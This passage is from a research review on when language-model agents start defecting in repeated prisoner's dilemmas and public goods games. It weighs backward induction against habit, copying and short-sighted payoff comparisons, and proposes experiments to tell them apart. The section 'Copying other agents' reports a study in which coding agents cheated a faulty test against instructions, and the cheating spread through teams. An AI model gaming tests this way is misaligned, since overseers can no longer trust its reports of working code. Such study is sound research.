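However, none of the programs the models played against used the round number, so none was set to defect near the end. Against a partner that copies the model's last move, defecting in round 10 alone earns 8 points over the last two rounds, while defecting in both earns 6. A model that had worked out the partner's rule from the first eight rounds would therefore have been right to wait until round 10 to defect. The experiment could reveal the first step of backward induction, defecting in the last round, but gave models little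 reason to take the second step of defecting in round 9.

Affonso suggests that Gemini 3 Pro was building a reputation, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues. There is some support for this in the written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models, which often used the words "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then switched to "strategic" and "defect" in round 10.

The switch in round 10 is weak evidence, because a model that is about to defect will probably write about defecting whatever its reason. The earlier mentions of reputation are more informative, but counting words doesn't show what role reputation played in the choice. The same choices also fit a simpler rule of copying the partner until the last round and then defecting, which a model could follow without any view of what its partner believes. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 77.5 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and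 2.8 percent after a defection, which is roughly what this rule would produce.

The reputation account also assumes that the model cooperates early to gain in later rounds. That assumption is better supported if the same model defects when there is no later round, as GPT-5 did in all 50 trials of the single-round test by Pal and colleagues. When more rounds were to come, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Of the models in that study, GPT-5 best fits the idea of cooperating for future gain, but its behaviour doesn't show that it was thinking about its reputation.

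Training a model to write a long reasoning trace doesn't guarantee that it will defect in the last round. In Affonso's results, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 cooperated at about the same rate throughout, whereas GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, almost always defected in round 10.

### Group games with ten rounds

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no such drop. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one token left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off and the group 0.6 tokens better off. A player therefore earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

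Teo measured contributions by round, so finding τ requires first deciding how small a contribution counts as defection. People in an earlier experiment with the same rules had reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size. In the tenth round, the largest instruction-tuned model still contributed about 8 of its 20 tokens.

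Teo then varied the prompt's description of when the game would end. In one version, the game lasted ten rounds. In the other, it continued after each round with a probability of 80 percent. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed length, while the smaller models and those without instruction tuning showed no difference. Teo also added "This is the final round" to the prompt. The largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings, and he treated the exception as noise.

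Teo concludes from this that the model recognises whether a game has a fixed or an open end and retrieves a level of cooperation that goes with that type of game. On this account, the model doesn't work out what to do from the number of rounds left.

Contributions were higher in the open-ended game, but a player who reasoned about future punishment would also contribute more when the end was uncertain, so this result alone doesn't favour the recall account. The open-ended game's short length fits recall slightly better. With an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, it lasts five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed version. But a careful reasoner could still contribute more in the open-ended game, because it has no known last round from which cooperation can unravel.

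Teo's argument therefore depends mainly on the missing drop in the final round, and his prompts make that result hard to interpret. The ordinary prompt listed past rounds but didn't number the current one, so the model had to count the entries to identify round 10. The prompt that announced the final round said the task lasted ten rounds but included a history of only two. A model that ignored the announcement may have failed to infer why it mattered, or it may have relied on the conflicting information instead.

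### Model size, type of game and form of answer

Teo attributes the contrast with Affonso's results to size, since the most advanced models Affonso tested probably have well over 32 billion parameters. Size may explain part of the contrast, but it can't explain all of it. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and still cooperated in the last round against every partner in the games run by Pal and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, showed no drop in cooperation, whereas Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro, showed a sharp one.

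The type of game could matter too. In the prisoner's dilemma a player must cooperate or defect, but in Teo's game a player can contribute any amount from 0 to 20 tokens. A moderate contribution may look like a sensible compromise in every round, including the last. Teo's largest model also raised its contribution by about half a token or more for each extra token in the others' average contribution. When several copies of such a model play together, each copy's steady contributions help keep the others' contributions up.

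Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that a public goods game doesn't prevent last-round defection. Affonso's figures combine such games with the prisoner's dilemma, and Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate in round 10 was zero across the combined games, so it must have defected at the end of the public goods games too. Separating the effects of size and type of game would require running the same models in both games with the same description of the last round.

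The form of the answer also differed. Teo asked for only a number, and Pal and colleagues asked for only a letter, whereas Affonso's models wrote some text with each choice. Writing out a few steps may help a model notice what is special about round 10. GPT-5 fits this explanation, since the researchers set it to reason at length before giving its letter. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't fit, because it never defected in the ten-round games even though Google trained it to reason before answering.

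*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reported a shift toward defection in a three-player public goods game. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large were told at the start that there would be ten rounds. Each player either contributed 10 points or kept them. The program multiplied the total contributed by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided the result equally. Contributing therefore left a player 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 points worse off than keeping the points, whatever the others did, although all three gained if everyone contributed. The prompts were in English or Vietnamese and told each agent to be cooperative or selfish.

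Cooperation started at roughly 40 to 60 percent and declined over the ten rounds. It was higher when the multiplier was larger, and it usually fell faster with Vietnamese prompts. The three agents' choices also differed from one another less often as the game went on, and the researchers describe the agents as converging on defection by the end.

These results are cooperation rates, not values of τ, and they don't isolate an effect of the last round. With Vietnamese prompts, much of the decline came in the first three rounds, far from the end. Agents that stop contributing because others stopped would produce the same curve in a game of unknown length, and Huynh and colleagues didn't run such a game for comparison. Growing agreement among agents isn't evidence of a last-round effect either. Agents with selfish instructions contributed at most about 2 percent of the time, so they agreed with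 each other from early in the game.

The same researchers also had the models play a ten-round, two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku cooperated more as the game went on. The model shifted in opposite directions in two games of the same length, which would be surprising if the approaching last round were the main influence on its choices.

### Hidden horizons and misread payoffs

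*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* withdrew a comparison with backward induction that came from a mismatch between the paper and the program. The first version described games with a random length of 7 to 15 rounds and a maximum that the players knew, but the program never showed the models any limit.

If the models had been told that round 15 was the last, cooperation of around 90 percent in that round would have meant that they rarely took even the first step of backward induction. They weren't told, so their behaviour resembles that of the five models that all cooperated when Pal and colleagues told them to expect at least ten rounds.

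The audit also found that a limit on response length had caused some models to return empty answers, which the program had replaced with fixed actions without any warning. Such an error would be especially damaging for τ, because a single inserted defection can lower it by several rounds and an inserted cooperation can hide the model's real first defection. Affonso avoided this by excluding any game with an unreadable answer, which happened in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

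A model may also be given the length of the game but respond little to the payoffs. Pal and colleagues tested how models respond to payoffs in a repeated game with no stated end. Each player earned 10 points for mutual cooperation and x points for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 + x points and the cooperator got nothing. As x rises from 0 to 10, defection becomes more tempting and mutual cooperation loses its advantage over mutual defection.

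When x is 10, each player earns 10 points whether both cooperate or both defect. Cooperating then only transfers 10 points from one player to the other, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation in all 50 trials, compared with 14 for Gemini and 8 for GPT-5. The game's resemblance to a familiar kind may have triggered a learned tendency to cooperate in the first three models.

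A preference for the letter L could also have contributed, because L always meant cooperation in this experiment and came first in the prompt. It can't be the only reason Claude and GPT-4o cooperated, since both chose R every time in the single-round game. But if a model's opening move doesn't change when cooperation stops being useful, its cooperation in a ten-round game is poor evidence that it has weighed future gains against the immediate gain from defecting.

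A model can also mistake penalties for rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Huynh and colleagues, the points were penalties, so lower numbers were better. Both players got 6 points if they chose option A and 2 if they chose option B. If they chose differently, the player with A got none and the player with B got 10. Option A was therefore defection. If the same numbers were rewards, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but A would be cooperation.

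The researchers suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku made this mistake when the prompt was in Vietnamese and all the numbers were a tenth as large. A model that misunderstood the points this way and was trying to cooperate would choose A in round 1. The program would record a defection and give the model a τ of 1, the same value it would give an agent that had reasoned all the way back from round 10.

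## First defection across episodes in language-model agents

A language-model agent can learn to defect earlier only if information from one episode reaches the next. This can happen in three ways. The program that runs the games can paste records of earlier games into the prompt. A person, or often another language model, can write notes or lessons for the agent to read before it plays again. Or training can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces.

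Without any of these, successive episodes are repeated samples from the same distribution, like the 20 games per setting in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Their order doesn't matter, so any fall across episodes in τ, the round of first defection, would be due to chance.

How long the effects of experience last also depends on how the experience is stored. An agent that relies on a record in its prompt returns to its original play once someone deletes the record. Notes keep only what their writer thought important. Changed weights affect later games even if the prompt contains nothing about earlier ones.

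### Societies of five agents

Jung and colleagues pasted earlier games into the prompt. One experiment in their framework, SODE (Social Dynamics Evaluation), uses groups of five agents, which they call societies. In each episode, every pair in a society plays one ten-round game with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so there are ten games per episode and each agent plays four.

All five agents in a society run on the same model. The researchers tested five open-weight models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are instruction-tuned, while Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and Olmo 3 7B Think are reasoning models.

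In different societies, 0, 40 or 100 percent of the agents were "resilient cooperators". The idea comes from the experiment by Mao and colleagues, in which people who chose to keep cooperating stabilised τ for the rest. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the resilient cooperators to cooperate by default, treat an occasional defection as a mistake, retaliate only briefly and "Avoid end-game defection". The other agents, called rational players, had no such persona, although they were instructed in the ordinary prompt to maximise their total score.

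A late τ in a resilient cooperator therefore mostly shows that the agent followed its instructions. Only the rational players' τ can help show whether agents learned backward induction.

Jung and colleagues plotted mean τ for each episode to look for the shift that would suggest learned backward induction. However, the effects they tabulated compare societies rather than episodes. In the table below, the columns for rational players give the change when two of the five agents were resilient cooperators instead of none. The last column compares resilient cooperators in that mixed society with those in a society of only resilient cooperators. A positive change in τ means later defection.

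| Model | Type | Rational players' τ (rounds) | Rational players' cooperation (percentage points) | Resilient cooperators' τ (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | +1.34 | +14.2 | −1.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Reasoning | +0.46 | +11.8 | −3.42 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Reasoning | +0.03 | +0.9 | −3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.00 | −11.5 | −1.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | −2.86 | −8.9 | −6.45 |

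For the rational players as a group, τ rose by 0.61 rounds in the reasoning models and fell by 1.44 in the instruction-tuned ones. Jung and colleagues conclude that resilient cooperators improved the other agents' play only in the reasoning models.

The contrast between the two types is based on very few models. The group figures are close to the plain averages of the models' own values, 0.61 for reasoning models and −1.43 for instruction-tuned models. Llama's τ didn't change, so Gemma accounts for the whole drop among instruction-tuned models. Qwen accounts for most of the rise among reasoning models, while Olmo, also a reasoning model, behaved more like Llama than like Qwen on this measure. With only two instruction-tuned models, the drop could easily be particular to Gemma.

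These effects also don't show whether the agents learned across episodes. If rational players' mean τ were 6.0 in every episode of one society and 7.3 in every episode of the other, the difference would be 1.3 rounds, about the same as Qwen's, with no trend in either society. It would be equally large if τ had fallen by three rounds in both. Jung and colleagues don't report testing whether τ changed from the first episodes to the last, and they don't say in the text how many episodes the societies played.

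The paper doesn't claim to have found learned backward induction. It says τ is a useful marker in people because they usually cooperate and then defect, whereas its agents often switched back and forth or defected at random early in the game. It still uses τ to compare societies. That is reasonable if τ just means the first break in cooperation, but then a difference in τ can't show when agents planned to stop cooperating.

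Llama's results show how τ can miss a change in play. Its rational players cooperated 11.5 percentage points less in the mixed society, but their mean τ stayed the same. The extra defections must have come mostly after the first one in each game, where they don't affect τ.

### Fewer partners to retaliate against

A rational player's τ can rise when its society includes resilient cooperators, even if its own plan stays the same. Without them, all four of its partners are other rational players, but in a society with two of them, they make up half of its partners. Resilient cooperators are less likely to defect first, so the rational player has less defection to retaliate against.

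The slip model from earlier gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose each rational player defects by accident in 5 percent of rounds and otherwise cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for good. A rational player's mean τ is 7.25 against another rational player and 8.62 against a partner who never defects first. If half of its partners never defect first, the mean is 7.94, a rise of about 0.7 rounds. This is slightly more than the 0.61 that Jung and colleagues found for the reasoning models.

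In this calculation, a constant slip rate produces a rise of at most about 0.85 rounds, so Qwen's rise of 1.34 rounds probably has another cause. Qwen's agents may have defected more often in the first few rounds than later, which would give their partners an early reason to retaliate. Qwen's agents may also have changed their own plans after reading a more cooperative record. The published averages combine first movers with retaliators, and choosing between these explanations would require separating them.

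Retaliation probably also explains the largest change in τ in the table. In Gemma's mixed society, the resilient cooperators first defected 6.45 rounds earlier than in the society made up entirely of them. Since τ can't be higher than 11, their mean τ in the mixed society was at most about 4.5.

Three of each resilient cooperator's four partners were rational players. If the two resilient cooperators treated each other as they would have in the other society, the whole drop came from their games with rational players, where τ would have fallen by about 8.6 rounds, to 2.4 or lower. Agents instructed to keep cooperating and to avoid defecting at the end are unlikely to have started defecting this early on their own. Most likely, Gemma's rational players defected in the first round or two and the resilient cooperators responded, so the last round had little to do with their low τ.

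### What the record contained

Jung and colleagues' two descriptions of the agents' record, as totals or as a round-by-round list, also affect how to read any trend.

The full record grows by 40 rounds per episode for each agent. Suppose an agent's partners defected in 4 of those 40 rounds. All four partners may have defected in round 10, or one may have defected from round 7 onward while the others cooperated to the end. If the agent expected the same behavior in the next episode, it would do best to defect in round 9 in the first case and to wait until round 10 in the second, since three of its four partners would cooperate until then. The totals are the same in both cases, so only the round-by-round record could help the agent choose when to defect.

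Until someone checks which version the SODE program used, nobody can match a fall in τ to the information that might have caused it.

Jung and colleagues also counted words in the agents' reasoning. In societies with resilient cooperators, the reasoning models used words such as "trust" and "mutual" 1.26 times per 100 words, up from 0.70. Their use of words such as "exploit" and "betray" also rose, from 0.54 to 0.89. Neither list includes "last", "final" or "remaining", so the counts can't show whether the agents thought about the end of the game.

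### A calculation that ignores the end

Qwen3's comparison of single-round payoffs comes from another part of the study, where single agents played 30-round games against programs. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting. Defecting therefore looks better by p + 1, which is at least 1 point, in every round, whether or not the game has a known end. In round 14 of one game, Qwen3 estimated p at 0.5 from the history and calculated 3 points for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating.

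The calculation treats p as fixed, which is badly wrong for two of the four programs in the experiment. These "generous" programs always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, but if the agent defected while the program cooperated, the program's chance of cooperating in the next round fell to 18 percent in one version and 8 percent in the other. In the long run, an agent that always defected would earn about 2.2 points per round against the first version and 1.6 against the second, compared with 3 for cooperating.

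Qwen3's reason for defecting is also nearly the opposite of the one in backward induction. An agent that reasons backward defects in round 9 because it expects its partner to defect in round 10. Qwen3 calculates that defecting has the greatest advantage when the partner is certain to cooperate, so a record full of cooperation would strengthen the case for defecting.

Qwen3 can't have made this calculation in every round of the group experiment. If it had, its τ would have been 1 in every society, but τ rose when resilient cooperators were added. Qwen3 made the calculation at most some of the time, and changes in how often it did so could affect τ.

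Jung and colleagues tried to correct this short-sightedness by adding a reminder to the prompt that maximising the payoff of a single round might not lead to the highest total. With the reminder, Qwen3 cooperated more and first defected later in societies with two resilient cooperators. The difference was smaller and less consistent for Llama, the only other model they tested this way.

The reminder gives an agent reason to reconsider if it has been comparing single-round payoffs, but not if it has been using backward induction, which already accounts for the total over all rounds. Qwen3's later defection is therefore easier to explain if short-sighted calculations had been causing the early defections.

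The 30-round games provide some evidence that the reminder did more than hint that the researchers wanted cooperation. In those games, the reminder increased the gap between Qwen3's cooperation with generous programs and its cooperation with exploitative ones from 53 to 80 percentage points, and its cooperation with exploitative programs still collapsed quickly. A general hint to cooperate should have raised cooperation with both kinds of program.

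### Longer records in games with no known end

The agents in SODE had more to read with every episode, and this alone might have changed their play. Liu and colleagues found that longer records often reduced cooperation in games with no known last round. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 84.9 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last three rounds, but in only 36.2 percent when it could see five. If agents in SODE reacted the same way, the 40 rounds from a single episode would have been more than enough to lower τ.

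But Gemma 3 12B, which Jung and colleagues also used, cooperated in 100 percent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma at every record length from 1 to 80, so a long record doesn't always make it defect. Its early defections in SODE might have come from the known last round, the changing partners, the wording of the prompt or the content of the record. All of these differed between the two experiments, so the comparison can't show that the known last round was the cause.

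Liu and colleagues also paired agents that could see 2 past rounds with agents that could see 80. In a trust game between two Llama 4 Scout agents, the one that could see 2 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points more often than the one that could see 80. Since the agents used the same model and played in the same games, the difference in visible history probably caused the gap.

Comparisons of early and late episodes need to account for prompt length, because an agent in its twentieth episode has both more experience and a longer prompt than in its first. In the reasoning traces that Liu and colleagues analysed, words about cooperation and mutual benefit were less common when the record was longer, while words about risk and betrayal were about equally common. An agent could therefore start defecting earlier because it has stopped planning for mutual gain, without having worked out anything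 new about the end of the game.

### Copying other agents

Agents can also change their behaviour by copying others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the test, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

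When agents worked alone, 7 percent broke the rule. Agents in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the agents were responding to the text in their context.

One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. But Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case.

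Copying can produce a gradual trend in a group. Vaid placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Without that comparison, the rise could be mistaken for agents slowly working out on their own how to beat the test.

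In a prisoner's dilemma, copying could make τ fall in much the same way. An agent that sees a partner defect in round 10 might do the same in the next episode, and others might then copy both of them. If one agent in the group defects from round 5, all of them could end up defecting from round 5.

Exact copying, however, can lower the group's mean τ only to that of its earliest defector, because there is no earlier defection to copy. To go from round 10 to round 9, an agent must do something it hasn't seen. Random slips weaken this limit. If one agent defects by accident in round 4, others can copy that defection from the record, and an even earlier slip can lower τ again.

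The comparison with cheating is inexact. Vaid suggests that agents copied the cheat partly because the record showed them code that worked, but an agent needs no example to know how to defect. The share of agents that copied the cheat also fell, from 96 to 68 percent, when a note said that an audit had reversed its acceptance. The prompt that Jung and colleagues printed listed past choices with no sign of approval, so agents might copy them less readily.

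Vaid also tested whether the habit would carry over to a new problem with an empty team record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem had also come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Most of the effect therefore depended on the agent having the earlier conversation in its prompt.

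### Lessons written between games

Notes had a much larger effect in Madmoun and Lahlou's *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025). Four instruction-tuned models, including Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3, played a sequence of increasingly complex games: a three-round prisoner's dilemma for two players, a three-round version for four, a short public goods game, and a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. After each game but the last, Claude Opus 4.1 read the results and wrote a lesson of a few sentences, which the program added to the players' prompts for later games.

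After one two-player game, the lesson recorded that the players had cooperated early and defected in the last round. Its advice was to either cooperate unconditionally or defect from round 1. In the four-player game that followed, all four players cooperated at first and defected in round 3. The next lesson called "preemptive defection from round 1" the dominant strategy.

An agent that followed this advice in another three-round game would move its first defection from round 3 to round 1 in one step. The advice matches the conclusion of backward induction for a game of that length, but the lesson has no step that works out what to do in round 2. The reason it gives is that three rounds are too few for players to coordinate a punishment. Because Claude wrote the lesson, a player's τ could fall to 1 even if the player never reasoned about the end of the game.

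Some players also applied lessons from earlier games where they didn't fit. In round 1 of the ten-round game, a DeepSeek agent cited the earlier prisoner's dilemma as a reason to defect immediately, although the new game was longer and allowed punishment. Groups that played the full sequence earned 153.6 tokens per player in the final game, compared with 211.7 for groups that played only that game.

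To test whether the lessons caused the loss, Madmoun and Lahlou repeated the sequence with bland advice, such as to consider the options carefully. Players then earned 251.1 tokens, so the strategic advice was the cause. This also means the content of memory matters more than its type. Notes had little effect in Vaid's experiment but a large effect here, where the writer was asked to extract strategic advice from the results.

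The study provides no series of τ values because the rules changed from one game to the next. It does include a reasoning trace that Madmoun and Lahlou describe as showing a sophisticated understanding of backward induction. In round 3 of the two-player game, a Mixtral agent notes that its partner has cooperated twice and probably has a cooperative strategy. Since no rounds remain after this one, the agent decides to defect, which earns more whatever the partner does.

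This is last-round defection, the first step of backward induction. The second step would have required the agent to predict in round 2 that its partner would defect in round 3, but the agent still predicted cooperation in round 3.

The agent also didn't learn this step from the lessons, because the trace comes from the first game in the sequence, before Claude had written any. The prompt for that game also stated how many rounds remained after the current one, so the agent didn't have to work out that round 3 was the last.

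Agents that had played no earlier games gave the same reason in the ten-round game. In round 10, a Qwen 2.5 72B agent decided to contribute nothing because there would be no more opportunities for cooperation or punishment. Teo found no such response to the last round in Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Size may have made a difference, but the prompts and rules also differed.

The Qwen agent's reasoning also skips a step. Players could still punish each other after seeing the round 10 contributions. A player reasoning backward would first work out that nobody who wants only tokens would pay to punish then. The agent reached the same decision by treating the game as already over.

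### Training the weights

Changing a model's weights can have a lasting effect on its play, but it can also change the model's preference for cooperation. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on reasoning from a public goods game, selected for its focus on long-term consequences. After training, the model cooperated in 100 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown 80 past rounds, up from 85.3 percent. About 98 percent of the selected examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead. Similar training before a game of known length could raise τ without changing the model's ability to reason backward.

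In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models by having each one play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. They used reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they led to more points than usual. The prompt left out the game's name and called the options A and B, to make it harder for the models to rely on what they had read about the game.

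All the models initially scored above the mutual-defection payoff, then gradually fell to that level during training. Piche and colleagues reported average points but did not track τ. They also don't state whether the prompt specified the number of rounds.

We can still estimate the final τ in one of their comparisons. Qwen 2.5 7B, trained without the researchers' addition to the method, finished with an average of 1.0 point per round. If the payoffs were the usual ones, as the reported averages suggest, both players must have defected in nearly every round, so τ was about 1.

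The addition, called Advantage Alignment, takes into account how a player's choices affect what its partner gains and does next. Players trained with it averaged 2.96 points per round. They would have averaged 2.8 if both had cooperated for nine rounds and then defected. Even if the whole shortfall from full cooperation came from independent defections in the last round, each player would have defected there in only about 30 percent of games, so τ was 11 in most games. However, two of eight training runs ended in greedy play.

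The same model learned to defect from the start under one training method and to cooperate to the end under another. Neither result shows how well it could reason about the last round. Piche and colleagues also mention that it made no noticeable difference whether the training games had a fixed or random length. If so, the collapse into defection probably didn't depend on knowing when the game would end.

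In a second experiment with changing weights, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained pairs of agents in repeated games to see whether one agent could steer how the other learned, which is a different question from when defection begins.

Average points are a poor substitute for τ during training. Suppose two players' average has fallen to 2 points per round in a ten-round game. They may be cooperating for five rounds and then defecting for five, which gives a τ of 6. Or they may each be defecting at random in about 62 percent of rounds, which gives a mean τ of only 1.6. In the first case, defection could have spread backward from the last round, while in the second it has become more common throughout the game.

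## Experiments that would tell backward induction from its rivals

Suppose a language-model agent has played thirty ten-round episodes, and its first-defection round, τ, has fallen from 10 to 8. Most of its partners now defect from round 9. At least five explanations fit:

- Recursion: the agent reasons back from round 10 and stops at round 8, because it expects its partners to reason one step less far.
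- Best response to experience: the agent has counted when partners defected and now defects one round sooner.
- Habit: the agent defects in round 8 because of the number itself, whatever the game's length.
- One-round payoffs: the agent compares the points for a single round, and does so more often as its record grows.
- Noise or copying: stray defections have become more frequent, or the agent repeats defections that it has read in its record.

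An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by changing the game after episode 30. The table gives the τ that each explanation predicts after each change.

| Change after episode 30 | Recursion | Best response to experience | Habit | One-round payoffs | Noise or copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player knows the length any more | Later than 8 | About 8 at first | 8 | No change | No change |
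| The game has 6 rounds | 4 | 4 or 7 at first, then adapts | 7 (never defects) | Unrelated to the length | Unrelated to the length |
| The agent knows that its partner defects from round 6 | 5 at once | 5 after several games | 7, in retaliation | Unrelated to the partner's plan | 6 after several games, if copying |
| The agent knows that its partner never defects first | 10 at once | Moves later slowly, if at all | 8 | No change | No change |
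| The record lists past rounds in shuffled order | About 8 | No steady threshold | 8 | No change | Earlier, if copying |
| The agent states a full plan before round 1 | A threshold that depends on the length | One round before most past partners | Round 8 | Defect in every round | No consistent plan |

The recursion column assumes that the agent keeps the same view of how far its partners reason, unless the experimenter tells it what those partners will do.

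Researchers have run some of these tests on language models. Pal and colleagues hid the length in single games, as did Teo. Jung and colleagues used programmed partners. Using such tests to explain why τ falls over many episodes is still a proposal, as are the tests that change the game's length, use a partner with an announced threshold, or shuffle the record.

### Hiding or moving the last round

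GPT-5 no longer defected in round 10 when Pal and colleagues left the length open, but it had played no earlier games. To explain why first defection moves earlier over thirty episodes, the experimenter has to hide the length after that shift has happened. The experimenter also has to tell the agent that its partner doesn't know the length, because otherwise the agent may expect the partner to keep planning around round 10. The game should continue well past round 10 to leave time for a late defection.

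An agent that still defects in round 8 is not reasoning backward from the end. If it cooperates for longer, it may be reasoning backward, but it may also have noticed that its old record no longer applies, or it may generally cooperate more in open-ended games. Teo gives this last explanation for the behaviour of his largest model.

Changing the length of the game avoids this difficulty because both games have a known end. An agent with a τ of 8 in a ten-round game defects in the last three rounds. If it also defects in the last three rounds of a six-round game, its τ there is 4. An agent with a habit of defecting in round 8 never reaches that round in the shorter game, so it cooperates throughout and has a τ of 7.

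Lengthening the game to 14 rounds would also separate the two, since backward induction predicts a first defection in round 12 and the habit predicts one in round 8. But the agent could defect by mistake in any of the eleven rounds before round 12, and a mistake around round 8 would look like the habit. The six-round game avoids this problem because the habit predicts no defection at all, a result that random mistakes can't produce.

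A τ of 4 still doesn't establish recursion. An agent that has counted how many rounds before the end its partners usually defect would also choose 4. Experimenters should therefore give the same six-round game to a fresh copy of the model with no record of the thirty episodes. If the copy's τ is also 4, the episodes probably didn't cause the result.

### Partners whose plan the agent knows

A partner that follows an announced rule removes any doubt about what the partner will do. Suppose it cooperates until round m unless the agent defects first, and defects for good from then on. With the usual points, an agent that starts defecting in an earlier round k earns

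3(k − 1) + 5 + (10 − k) = 2k + 12

The total rises by 2 points for each round the agent waits, so the best choice is to start defecting in the last round before m. Against a partner that defects from round 6, defecting from round 5 earns 22 points, while waiting until round 6 earns 20. Against a partner that never defects first, the best τ is 10, which earns 32 points, while defecting from round 1 earns 14.

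This last comparison is a good check for memorised answers. A model that repeats the textbook conclusion of defecting in every round loses 18 points against a partner that would have cooperated to the end. A model that compares one-round payoffs makes the same mistake.

However, an agent can find the right answer by adding up the total for each of ten possible plans, in any order. Success shows that it can plan over a whole game, but not that it can predict a partner who is also reasoning, which the later steps of backward induction require.

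The same programs can test this if the experimenter doesn't announce the rule. Suppose every partner defects from round 6 for another twenty episodes. An agent that best responds to experience should settle on defecting from round 5. An agent that expects its partners to adapt may move on to round 4 and then round 3, although each step lowers its score by 2 points. Defecting earlier than the best response would be evidence that the agent was reasoning about its partners' reasoning, provided that the hazard in rounds 1 and 2 stayed low enough to rule out noise.

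In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) studied people playing games of unknown length against a program whose strategy they knew. The program cooperated until the player defected, then defected for the rest of the game. In the main experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 games. Players had to pass a quiz on the program's rule, and in every round they saw its move before making their own.

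Mutual cooperation paid 75 points and mutual defection 30. Defecting against cooperation paid 120 points, and cooperating against defection paid 15. After each round, the game continued with a probability δ that the players knew. The average totals for the two simplest plans were

always cooperate: 75 / (1 − δ)

always defect: 120 + 30δ / (1 − δ)

These are equal when δ is 0.5. The best plan is to cooperate in every round when δ is above that value and to defect in every round when it is below. Cooperating first and defecting later is never best, because the chance that the game will end is the same after every round.

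Only two students and one online worker made the best choice all 48 times. Just over half of each group cooperated at least once after triggering the program's permanent defection, when cooperating could only lose them points. Many also cooperated at first and then defected for good. This pattern rose from 10 percent of students' games in the first half of the experiment to 14 percent in the second, and from 8 to 12 percent of online workers' games.

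Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing" and interpret it as a gamble on which round will be the last. They suggest that players wrongly believed the end became more likely as a game went on. A player who was sure a round was the last would be right to defect in it, so players may have misjudged when the game would end rather than what to do at the end.

The result complicates any test that hides the game's length, because an agent may still expect a particular last round. Asking a separate copy of the agent when it expects the game to end would help. Tests also need to examine the agent's choices, not just its points. Nineteen percent of the students earned at least as much as the best plan would have, mostly because their games happened to end soon after they defected.

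Duffy and colleagues point out that when the game's length is known, the best plan against their program is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This version would suit language models well. But if people do so badly against a partner they can predict perfectly, a model that fails the test may have trouble with planning of any kind, so its failure would be weak evidence about recursion in particular.

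### Altering the record or asking for a plan

An agent can best respond to experience only if its record shows when partners defected. The experimenter can remove this information by shuffling the ten rounds of each past game while keeping each round's pair of choices together. The number of defections stays the same, so comparing one-round payoffs using the partner's cooperation rate still gives the same result.

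Shuffling also changes how partners appear to behave. A partner who defected in rounds 9 and 10 may seem to have defected in round 3 and returned to cooperation in round 4. An agent could reasonably conclude that partners forgive defections and change its plan accordingly.

It may be better to keep each game orderly and change only the round in which defection begins. Suppose the real partners defected from round 9, but the edited record shows them defecting from round 6. An agent that best responds should now defect from round 5, one that copies should defect from round 6, and one that follows a habit should still defect from round 8. Liu and colleagues have already used invented histories to study language models, though in games without a known end.

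In the last test in the table, the agent gives a complete plan, including the round in which it would first defect if its partner had cooperated until then. The plan includes this threshold even when the partner would have defected sooner, so researchers would not have to reconstruct it, as Selten and Stoecker often did.

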